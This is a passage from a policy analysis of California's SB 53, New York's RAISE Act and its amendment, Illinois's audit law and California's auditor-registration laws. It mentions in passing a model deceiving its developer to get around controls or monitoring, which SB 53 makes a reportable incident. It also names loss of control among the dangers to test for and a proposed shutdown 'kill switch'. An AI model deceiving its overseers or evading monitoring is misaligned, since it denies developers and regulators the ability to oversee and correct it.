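The reasons for some of these changes are better documented than the reasons for dropping the audit. The California Chamber of Commerce had criticized the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the law covered. It argued that the legislature should make such decisions itself rather than hand them to an office without expertise in the subject. The September amendments largely gave the Chamber what it wanted. As a result, California needs a new statute to adjust a threshold, although Bommasani and colleagues had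 urged lawmakers to make thresholds easy to update.

The rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million is harder to explain. The committee had added the $100 million figure in July to spare startups, and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its transparency proposal. It did not record who asked for $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to any test based on company size, quoting the Working Group's warning that small companies can build influential and dangerous models, as China's DeepSeek had shown. Raising the threshold went against that warning because it left more developers with only the lighter duties.

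The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 29 to 8 the next day, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the final duties. The safety framework that large frontier developers must publish and follow has to describe their approach to ten subjects. These include:

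- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the measures the company takes to reduce that risk;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- the risks of using models inside the company.

SB 53 requires companies to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). But it lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and sets no minimum standard for either.

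A company must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So it seems a company could drop an inconvenient safety test and wait up to a month before telling anyone.

Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so.

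The July version would have required companies to disclose more about outside evaluations: how much access an evaluator had before release, whether the evaluator was independent, and what limits the company had placed on the evaluator's work. Bommasani and colleagues considered these details crucial because, without them, readers may treat a brief test by a paid contractor as strong evidence of safety. The July version would also have required companies to explain why they decided to release a model.

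Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand unredacted audit reports, but SB 53 gives the office no such right to the full text of published documents, so it would have to rely on its general powers or on a lawsuit.

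Some dangers arise before a model is released, so large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office can let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict.

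Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July the committee also wanted companies to report when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. This would have warned the state before anyone was hurt, but the final bill left out the requirement.

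Under SB 53, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment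 such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Other employees keep their existing right under California labour law to report violations. But the committee noted that the September amendments removed protection for contractors, including outside testers and auditors. They may be among the few outsiders who see a company's safety work directly.

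Under SB 53, large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they do not face this penalty.

A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for every company it can apply to, though penalties for several violations could add up. Part of the change from July was worse for companies. In July the committee had proposed a $10,000 limit for unknowing violations that endangered nobody, with 30 days to correct a first one. The enacted law has no such grace period, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error.

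### Which public body receives what

SB 53 spreads this information among several public bodies, and sends some of it only to the company's own website.

| Recipient | What it receives | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions | Anyone may read and compare them |
| Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports from developers and the public, and summaries of internal risk assessments | Must review developers' incident reports and publish no secrets from them; sends anonymised findings to the legislature and governor each year from 2027 |
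| Attorney general | Whistleblower reports | May sue large developers; sends anonymised findings to the legislature and governor each year from 2027 |
| Police or another suitable authority | Warnings of imminent danger within 24 hours | Responds under its ordinary powers |
| Department of Technology | No regular reports from developers | Recommends updated definitions to the legislature each year from 2027 |

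The Office of Emergency Services comes closest to being a supervisor. It has some relevant experience because it houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's work on cyber threats. But SB 53 does not let it inspect a company, test a model or order a change. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the law does not explicitly require it to review their summaries of internal risk, only to set up a channel for them and restrict who can see them.

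The attorney general can punish a company but has no duty to look for violations. The attorney general's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff (lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and about $2 million a year to carry out the bill, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The department said it could not do the work without extra money. Its estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the September amendments assigned to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

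SB 53 therefore doesn't require any public body to check each year whether a developer has kept the commitments in its framework. The attorney general might instead learn of a breach from an employee, an incident report, a journalist or a careful reader of the company's documents.

### Can published promises do the work of an audit?

The strongest defence of SB 53 is that it made voluntary promises enforceable. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that no existing law stopped a company from releasing a model without following its own safety policy. Under SB 53, a large developer that does this can face a penalty. Employees who know about it can report it as a violation of the law, and a company that denies it risks a second violation for making a false statement.

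The law also lets companies update their safety frameworks as they learn, without waiting for the legislature, and lets outsiders compare one company's rules with another's. Secure AI Project and its allies argued that companies should explain their methods to the public rather than follow technical standards set by the state.

Anthropic made a related argument. Several leading developers already published safety frameworks, but competition might tempt one to cut back. If all of them have to publish, none can gain an advantage by stopping. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, but it also applies to a compulsory audit, which would bind all large developers equally.

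A better argument against the audit is that, without agreed standards, a favourable report from an inexperienced firm could have made a company look safer than it was. The legislature would also have committed itself in 2025 to a form of audit that might have been out of date by 2030.

The main objection to the final law is that outsiders cannot see most of what a framework governs. Suppose a company promises in its framework that only a small group of staff may copy the weights of an unreleased model, but then gives access to hundreds more to speed up a project. A test of the model would not reveal this, and the company would not have to report it as an incident because nobody has died or been injured. An auditor could find the breach by comparing the access records with the framework.

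SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to report a breach, as defenders of the law can point out. But the employee has to know what the framework says, recognise the breach and be willing to risk their career, whereas an auditor is paid to look for breaches. Whistleblowing is also likely to work better for flagrant violations than for the gradual neglect of a tedious procedure.

Outside researchers can also check on companies by testing released models and comparing the results with what the companies have published. Outsiders have already alleged breaches of SB 53. But the law does not include the safe harbour that Bommasani and colleagues favoured, so researchers may still need a company's permission to run their tests. Even with a safe harbour, they could learn little about security or decision-making inside the company.

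SB 53 may also encourage companies to promise less, because they risk a penalty for breaking a precise commitment, and a vague commitment is harder to break. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a version of this problem in July, arguing that a developer should not have to keep using a safeguard merely because it appeared in a published protocol if a better one had since become available. The power to amend frameworks largely answers that complaint, but vague wording still has an advantage. The auditor's second question in the July clause would have exposed such wording every year.

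The deleted audit requirement, though limited, would have brought an outside auditor into the company every year, whether or not anything had visibly gone wrong. A developer can still commit to an annual outside audit in its framework, and SB 53 then requires it to keep that commitment until it changes the framework.

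## What did the amendments to New York's RAISE Act remove and add?

New York's legislators also began with a compulsory annual audit, but dropped it before they passed their bill. The bill they passed banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but they agreed to remove the ban in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul after the vote. The same deal added a state office that can write rules for frontier developers and charge them for its costs, and California's law has no equivalent.

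Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. It reached the Assembly on 5 March 2025, according to Open States' *A 6453*, and a matching version reached the Senate on 27 March. Both houses passed an amended text on 12 June. Governor Hochul signed that text unchanged on 19 December, so the table uses one column for both stages. On 27 March 2026, she signed a second bill that replaced it.

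| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Rewritten, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Required | None | None |
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes, including contractors | None | None |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or any model distilled from one of these | Same, but distilled models count only above $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, at any cost |
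| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| State access to the developer's full safety rules | Attorney general, on request | Attorney general and emergency services division, on request | No such right |
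| Highest penalties (first violation, later ones) | 5% and 15% of training compute costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Court orders to obey the act | Available | Available | Not in the act |
| Dedicated state office | None | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

### When the audit clause disappeared

As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The first audit would have been due when the act took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer.

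The clause gave the auditor the same access as the final text of SB 1047 did and required much the same published report, but it lacked SB 1047's supporting rules. The New York bill did not define independence, require a state body to set standards for auditors, or set a separate penalty for an auditor who misled readers. Auditors would still have had to check compliance with every duty in the section. One was a duty to have "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, so auditors would have had to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough as well as whether the company followed them.

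The amended print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) dated 9 June 2025, S 6953-B, has no audit clause. Both houses passed this version three days later, and Hochul signed it in December. Open States' *S 6953* lists amended Assembly prints on 16 May and 9 June, and amended Senate prints on 3 June and 9 June. Legislators therefore dropped the audit between mid-May and 9 June, at least six months before Hochul signed the bill.

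Several secondary accounts wrongly report a third-party audit requirement. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* and McKay's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* both listed audits among the duties in the bill that the legislature had just passed. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) makes a more consequential error. It describes the audit as part of the law signed in December and credits the March amendment with removing it. It gives the signed law's actual penalties, $10 million and $30 million, but also includes an audit clause and an employee section that the signed text does not contain. Cooley may have been working partly from an earlier print of the bill.

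*New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), which the policy-tracking firm MultiState published shortly after the vote, correctly reports that amendments before passage removed both the audit requirement and the employee protections. No version of the act since 9 June 2025 requires even a one-off audit.

The legislature itself removed the audit requirement, so the removal cannot have been one of the governor's conditions for signing. MultiState attributes it to concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits but doesn't say who raised them. Five days after the vote, California's Working Group published its final report, which called third-party risk assessment essential.

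The amendments that removed the auditor also relaxed, less noticeably, how detailed a developer's safety rules had to be. The introduced bill required enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed the rules. The June text required only that the rules enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act. With no auditor to read the rules, legislators had less reason to require that anyone be able to check compliance with them, but an attorney general trying to prove a breach would have needed the same detail.

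The employee section had protected contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as well as ordinary staff. It covered anyone with reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed a substantial risk of critical harm, even if the developer was breaking no law. According to MultiState, Bores said the section was removed because New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. The March amendment did not restore it, although New York was by then copying California's law, which has a whistleblower section.

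### How a chapter amendment works

Hochul obtained her changes through a procedure that gives New York's governors unusual influence over bills the legislature has already passed. MultiState explains that lawmakers by custom wait to send a bill until the governor asks for it, which can be as late as the end of the year. In the meantime, the governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and the leaders introduce a second bill to amend it. The second bill is called a "chapter amendment" because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

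The legislature does not have to pass the second bill after the governor has signed the first, but no legislature has broken such a deal. Hochul had used chapter amendments more than any previous governor, changing roughly one in seven of the bills she received.

The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December after a delay of almost six months. Cooley reports that she signed it ten days later, with a memo that set out her concerns and made her signature conditional on changes in 2026. Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment, S 8828, on 8 January. The Senate approved it 58 to 1 on 28 January and the Assembly approved it on 11 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

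The amendment postponed the act's start to 1 January 2027. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, but Hochul didn't sign the amendment until 27 March. The original act, including its ban on deploying dangerous models, was therefore technically in force for about a week.

### What happened to the deployment ban

The signed act barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would pose "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

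The text does not limit the ban to models that the developer itself judged too dangerous, although MultiState described it that way. Before anyone was hurt, the attorney general could have argued in court that a developer had judged wrongly and asked for a penalty or an order to stop.

This still fell far short of a licence, because a developer would not have needed anyone's permission to release a model. The state would have had to notice the danger, gather evidence and persuade a judge, probably after the release. The signed act gave the state some help by letting officials see the developer's safety and security protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers also had to keep records of their tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. But the act provided no technical staff to interpret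 the protocols or test records.

The chapter amendment, S 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one. This removed the ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards, the rule on test records, the state's right to see the full protocol and the clause on court orders. The amended act leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the attorney general might still be able to seek a court order under one of those laws.

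The case for dropping the ban is that there is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model poses an unreasonable risk. A company could have tested a model carefully, released it in good faith and then faced a $10 million claim because the state's experts interpreted the same test results differently. Anthropic had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds.

Without the ban, the amended act contains no minimum standard of safety. The signed version required a protocol whose protections would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm if they worked. The amended version requires a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company handles the risk, and lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer whose tests revealed a serious danger could release the model without violating the amended act if its framework allowed the release and it reported the results honestly.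 The amendment's statement of legislative intent mentions "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but none of the enforceable sections repeats the phrase.

### What New York copied from California

Most of the replacement text comes from SB 53, including the framework duties, transparency reports and definition of catastrophic risk. New York therefore gained some provisions that its legislature had not passed. Developers must now send summaries to the state describing the risks from using models internally. The new definition of harm also has a lower casualty threshold, and smaller frontier developers have some duties of their own.

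The amendments narrowed other parts of the act by copying California's law. The signed version covered models made by knowledge distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the computing cost more than $5 million. Companies often make cheaper versions of their main models this way. The amended act has no separate rule for distilled models, so a small but capable one can fall outside it.

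The amendments also narrowed the set of incidents that developers must report. The signed act would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time a warning is much less useful.

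The amendments made New York's rule on false statements somewhat stricter. The signed act banned only statements that a developer knew to be false or misleading, and only about documents the act required. The amended act bans any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

The bill's maximum penalties changed twice. As introduced, the bill set them as a share of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models. The June text replaced those shares with fixed sums, including $10 million in place of 5 percent. This raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered it for those that had spent more. The chapter amendment then cut both fixed sums by nine-tenths, though New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is still three times California's. In both states, only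 large frontier developers face these penalties.

### The new office and how developers pay for it

The largest addition is an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates banks and insurers. Under the signed act, safety reports would have gone to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Cooley notes that the Department of Financial Services already handles cyberattack reports from the companies it regulates, and calls it an active regulator.

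A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days, but both states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers. The public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

Large developers also send the office the summaries of internal risk every three months, unless it agrees to another schedule. In California a developer can set a different reasonable schedule without the state's agreement. Both kinds of report are exempt from New York's public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) emphasises. From 2028 the office must report annually to the governor and legislative leaders, with anonymised information about incidents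 and any recommended changes to the law.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement works more like a company register than a licensing system. The statement lists the developer's identity, addresses, main owners and three contacts for the office. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50 percent, and most will have none. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important details change.

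The office decides the statement's form and can ask for more information in it. But the act does not authorize the office to reject a complete statement on the grounds that a model is unsafe.

Large developers share all of the office's direct and indirect running costs in "pro rata shares". The act does not specify whether those shares depend on revenue, computing power or the number of companies. Developers pay for the office but cannot choose its staff or switch to another overseer, which avoids a weakness of hired auditors. The legislature also does not have to fund AI specialists from the general budget.

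With this office, New York revived part of the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener had removed from SB 1047. Like the office, the Division would have collected documents from developers and been funded partly by their fees. Its guidance would have gone further in addressing the safety measures themselves, but New York's office can impose some fines without going to court.

Those fines are small and cover only registration. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file a statement or to correct false information, plus an amount equal to any unpaid assessment. A company that refused to register for a full year would owe $365,000 in daily fines, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of any large frontier developer.

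The attorney general handles everything more serious and can sue large developers for the same kinds of violation as in California, including breaches of their own frameworks. The office must consider whether to pass reports to the attorney general but does not have to pass them on.

### What the office cannot do

The amended act gives the office no power to test a model, inspect a developer's premises or examine its staff and records. The office also cannot order a company to change its framework or delay a release. If an official doubts a quarterly summary that describes the risk from an internal model as low, they can question the developer's contact person for such inquiries, though the act does not expressly require an answer. The official can also alert the attorney general or another public body, but cannot demand the underlying test results.

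The office could narrow this gap by making rules. It may adopt regulations to implement the act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The act's examples include having developers provide information about the aftermath of incidents and send their frameworks to the office. A rule requiring developers to send unredacted frameworks could restore much of the access that the chapter amendment removed. This rulemaking power, which California gave to no agency, lets New York ask for more information without passing a new law.

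The office probably could not bring back the audit in the same way. It might be able to require a company that had already commissioned an outside review to submit the results. Ordering a company to commission one would go further, because the company would have to create new evidence rather than report what it has. A developer could reasonably argue in court that the legislature had considered that duty and rejected it.

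The act currently mentions outside assessors only in the disclosure duties that New York copied from SB 53. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this leaves third-party involvement almost entirely to the developer's discretion, and calls on the legislature to make third-party assessment compulsory. That description of the act fits its wording.

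### Who wanted what from the bargain

The sponsors presented the bill as a basic precaution. When it passed the Senate, Gounardes compared an AI model without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags (*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). On the day Hochul signed the bill, the sponsors' announcement called it "a new floor for AI safety" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). By then the sponsors had accepted that the chapter amendment would follow.

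The industry's clearest objections date from before the deal. thezvi recounts in *RTFB* that the venture capital firm a16z circulated a memo against the bill and reportedly phoned legislators. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. thezvi replied that none of those startups would have had to do anything, since the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. At the time, perhaps only one model, xAI's Grok 3, exceeded the compute threshold. thezvi supported the bill but considered it insufficient on its own.

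January's complaint was badly overstated, and the chapter amendment addressed the largest companies' worries more than that complaint. It lowered penalties, delayed the law's start, removed the deployment ban and let companies write one framework to satisfy both California and New York. But they had to accept and pay for a new specialist office, and they still had to report incidents within 72 hours. Cooley warns that the office's rules may cause the two states' regimes to diverge.

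Hochul publicly supported both regulating and promoting the AI industry. The findings in the chapter amendment include praise for New York's AI companies and universities. They also justify compulsory, standardised disclosure on the grounds that not all developers publish enough information voluntarily. The amendment became law while the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and matching California gave the two states a more consistent position to defend.

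### Preparations for January 2027

Spangler (2026) reported in Newsday that the office had its first full-time employee by September 2026 (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That left little more than three months to build a staff before the first reports could arrive. At about the same time, the local radio station WRFA reported that registration would begin in November (*AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026).

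On 10 November the office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January. At the same time, Hochul launched an AI research centre at the public university in Binghamton, backed by $55 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the companies that register. Bot Mutiny points out that neither the act nor the state's announcement names any company. The office must publish a list of those that file.

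A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit could be as important as DIGIT, because only the attorney general can seek the million-dollar penalties.

DIGIT's position within a financial regulator may also help other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The act lets the office send reports to other government bodies at its discretion and exempts those reports from New York's public records law.

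These preparations mostly concern registration and enforcement. Spangler reports that Hochul has suggested going further, with safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down an AI system. The office can make rules to implement the act and to gather or publish more information. A rule telling developers how to build their systems would fit poorly within that power, so a compulsory kill switch would probably need new legislation.

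## Did American lawmakers keep compulsory audits out?

Compulsory audits returned within months of New York's final amendments. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California followed in September with two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat proposed stricter audits than Illinois's, to be carried out by federally licensed organisations.

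### What Illinois requires

Much of the Illinois law comes from other states. SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, as well as its list of ten subjects that a safety framework must cover. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the register of large developers and the charge for the state's costs resemble New York's. Developers report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

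The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must register, but they have until 2028 to publish a framework and begin annual audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), suggests that companies use the time for a trial audit. It also notes that Illinois passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

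The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have shown competence, including by having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the act. To protect its secrets, it may make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and require confidentiality. An auditor who cannot keep notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. The act does not mention access to staff or computer systems, so an auditor who wants to interview engineers may have to rely on the company's cooperation.

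The auditor's report must:

- describe whether the developer has substantially complied;
- explain any material deviations and recommend improvements;
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest;
- describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed.

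The lead auditor must sign it. The last two items help readers judge the audit itself. For example, readers could learn that the auditor read only policy documents and saw no test results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency agency. These officials have no express right to the full version, but the act exempts unredacted audit reports from the state's public records law. So its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps through a lawsuit.

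A large developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. An audit report that describes a serious breach could therefore give the attorney general much of the evidence for a case. No California or New York official routinely receives such evidence. This risk also gives the developer a reason to argue to the auditor that a breach was not "material", and the auditor may hope to be hired again next year.

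The audit covers only one section of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with the whole act, but the deadlines for reporting incidents and the whistleblower protections are in other sections. The rule on false statements could still take auditors beyond routine checks, because they would need some view of what the catastrophic risk is to decide whether a company has misled the public about it.

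### How the audit differs from SB 1047's

The Illinois clause requires less of the auditor than the final version of SB 1047 did but is easier to enforce against a developer.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| First annual audits | 2026 | 2028 |
| Main question for the auditor | Did the developer take reasonable care to prevent critical harm? | Did the developer follow its own framework and the disclosure rules? |
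| Rules for auditors | A state agency would have written binding ones | Auditors follow "generally accepted" standards |
| Independence | Left to the agency's rules | No shared financial interests, no payment by results |
| The full report | The attorney general could have demanded it | Officials have no express right to it |
| Fine for skipping the audit | Only if this caused harm or an imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
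| Fine for a dishonest auditor | Yes | No |

A developer with a weak framework can pass the Illinois audit, though the audit's narrower question should cause fewer disputes than SB 1047's reasonable-care test. The Illinois clause is closer to the one California struck from SB 53, but it starts two years earlier and requires the developer to publish the report.

The most serious omission is supervision of the auditors. Illinois does not accredit them, assign anyone to review their work or penalise a misleading report. An auditor that overlooks an obvious breach may damage its reputation, but it faces no consequence under the act.

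Illinois also prepared for a federal law. A developer may follow federal rules instead of the state's if the emergency agency has designated them as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify. Congress could still override the Illinois law altogether, including this clause.

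### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported Illinois's SB 315 before Pritzker signed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 because it preferred federal regulation, and it had not criticised that bill's audit requirement. Its support for SB 315 therefore shows a change of mind about state regulation at least as much as about audits.

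Anthropic's change is easier to trace. In March 2024 it predicted that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing for widely deployed models. But it thought nobody yet knew what standards would work, and it wanted government, industry and academics to try out a system first. That July it asked California's legislature not to let the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred.

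In a June 2026 essay, which the California Assembly committee quotes at length, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If a model fell short of high safety standards, he argued, the government should block or reverse its release.

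Amodei's proposal goes well beyond the Illinois law. He wants outsiders to test models as well as audit companies, and he wants the results to determine whether a model can stay on the market. An auditor under the Illinois law might discover that a company had skipped the biological tests in its framework, but could not delay the launch. The closest precedent among the state bills is the June 2024 version of SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model without an auditor's certificate.

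A more detailed policy framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay would require developers to work regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and question the company about its safeguards. It would then publish a review stating whether the company's analysis was rigorous, whether its redactions were justified and whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. The evaluator would also generally be free to publish concerns about the company's conduct, as long as it protected confidential information. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer publishes the report and makes the redactions.

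The companies' support also fits their commercial interests. A compulsory audit binds their competitors too, and an audit against a company's own rules is much less threatening than a regulator that can block its products. These interests don't make their support insincere, but backing the Illinois bill committed them to far less than Amodei's proposal would.

### California regulates the auditors

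Newsom signed both of California's audit laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, lets assessors of AI risk gain official status as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). California's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify. Applicants must demonstrate expertise and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use.

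An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the company cannot control the IVO. The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for reasons that include conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance, but does not have to report what it found at any particular company.

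SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop or operate an AI system in California. Senator Jerry McNerney's office called the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive to take part is that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under standards identified through the law is relevant evidence. But the audit does not settle the case, and a developer might worry that an unfavourable assessment would help the other side.

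The companion law, AB 1405 by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the sale of audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an AI audit covered by the law without registering. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Like SB 813, AB 1405 does not require frontier developers to buy an audit.

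Registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or personal connection could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier, stricter version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company, and barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues had recommended such waiting periods because the hope of a future job can influence an auditor as much as a current offer.

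The timing limits how much these laws can help Illinois. Illinois's first annual audits can begin on 1 January 2028, the day California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before the registry must open. Illinois also doesn't require its auditors to hold a California designation, although one might help them show their competence.

### The commission that disappeared

SB 813 changed a great deal in the legislature. When McNerney introduced it in February 2025, it concerned "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", according to Plural Policy's *SB 813*. As it stood in January 2026, the bill would have placed a California AI Standards and Safety Commission under the Government Operations Agency, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

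By June the proposed commission had seven members and had been moved to the new Business and Consumer Services Agency. It would have written a minimum standard for auditors to check whether an AI system met California law, and an advanced standard to identify systems that were substantially safer than the law required. Only IVOs would have specialised in the advanced assessments.

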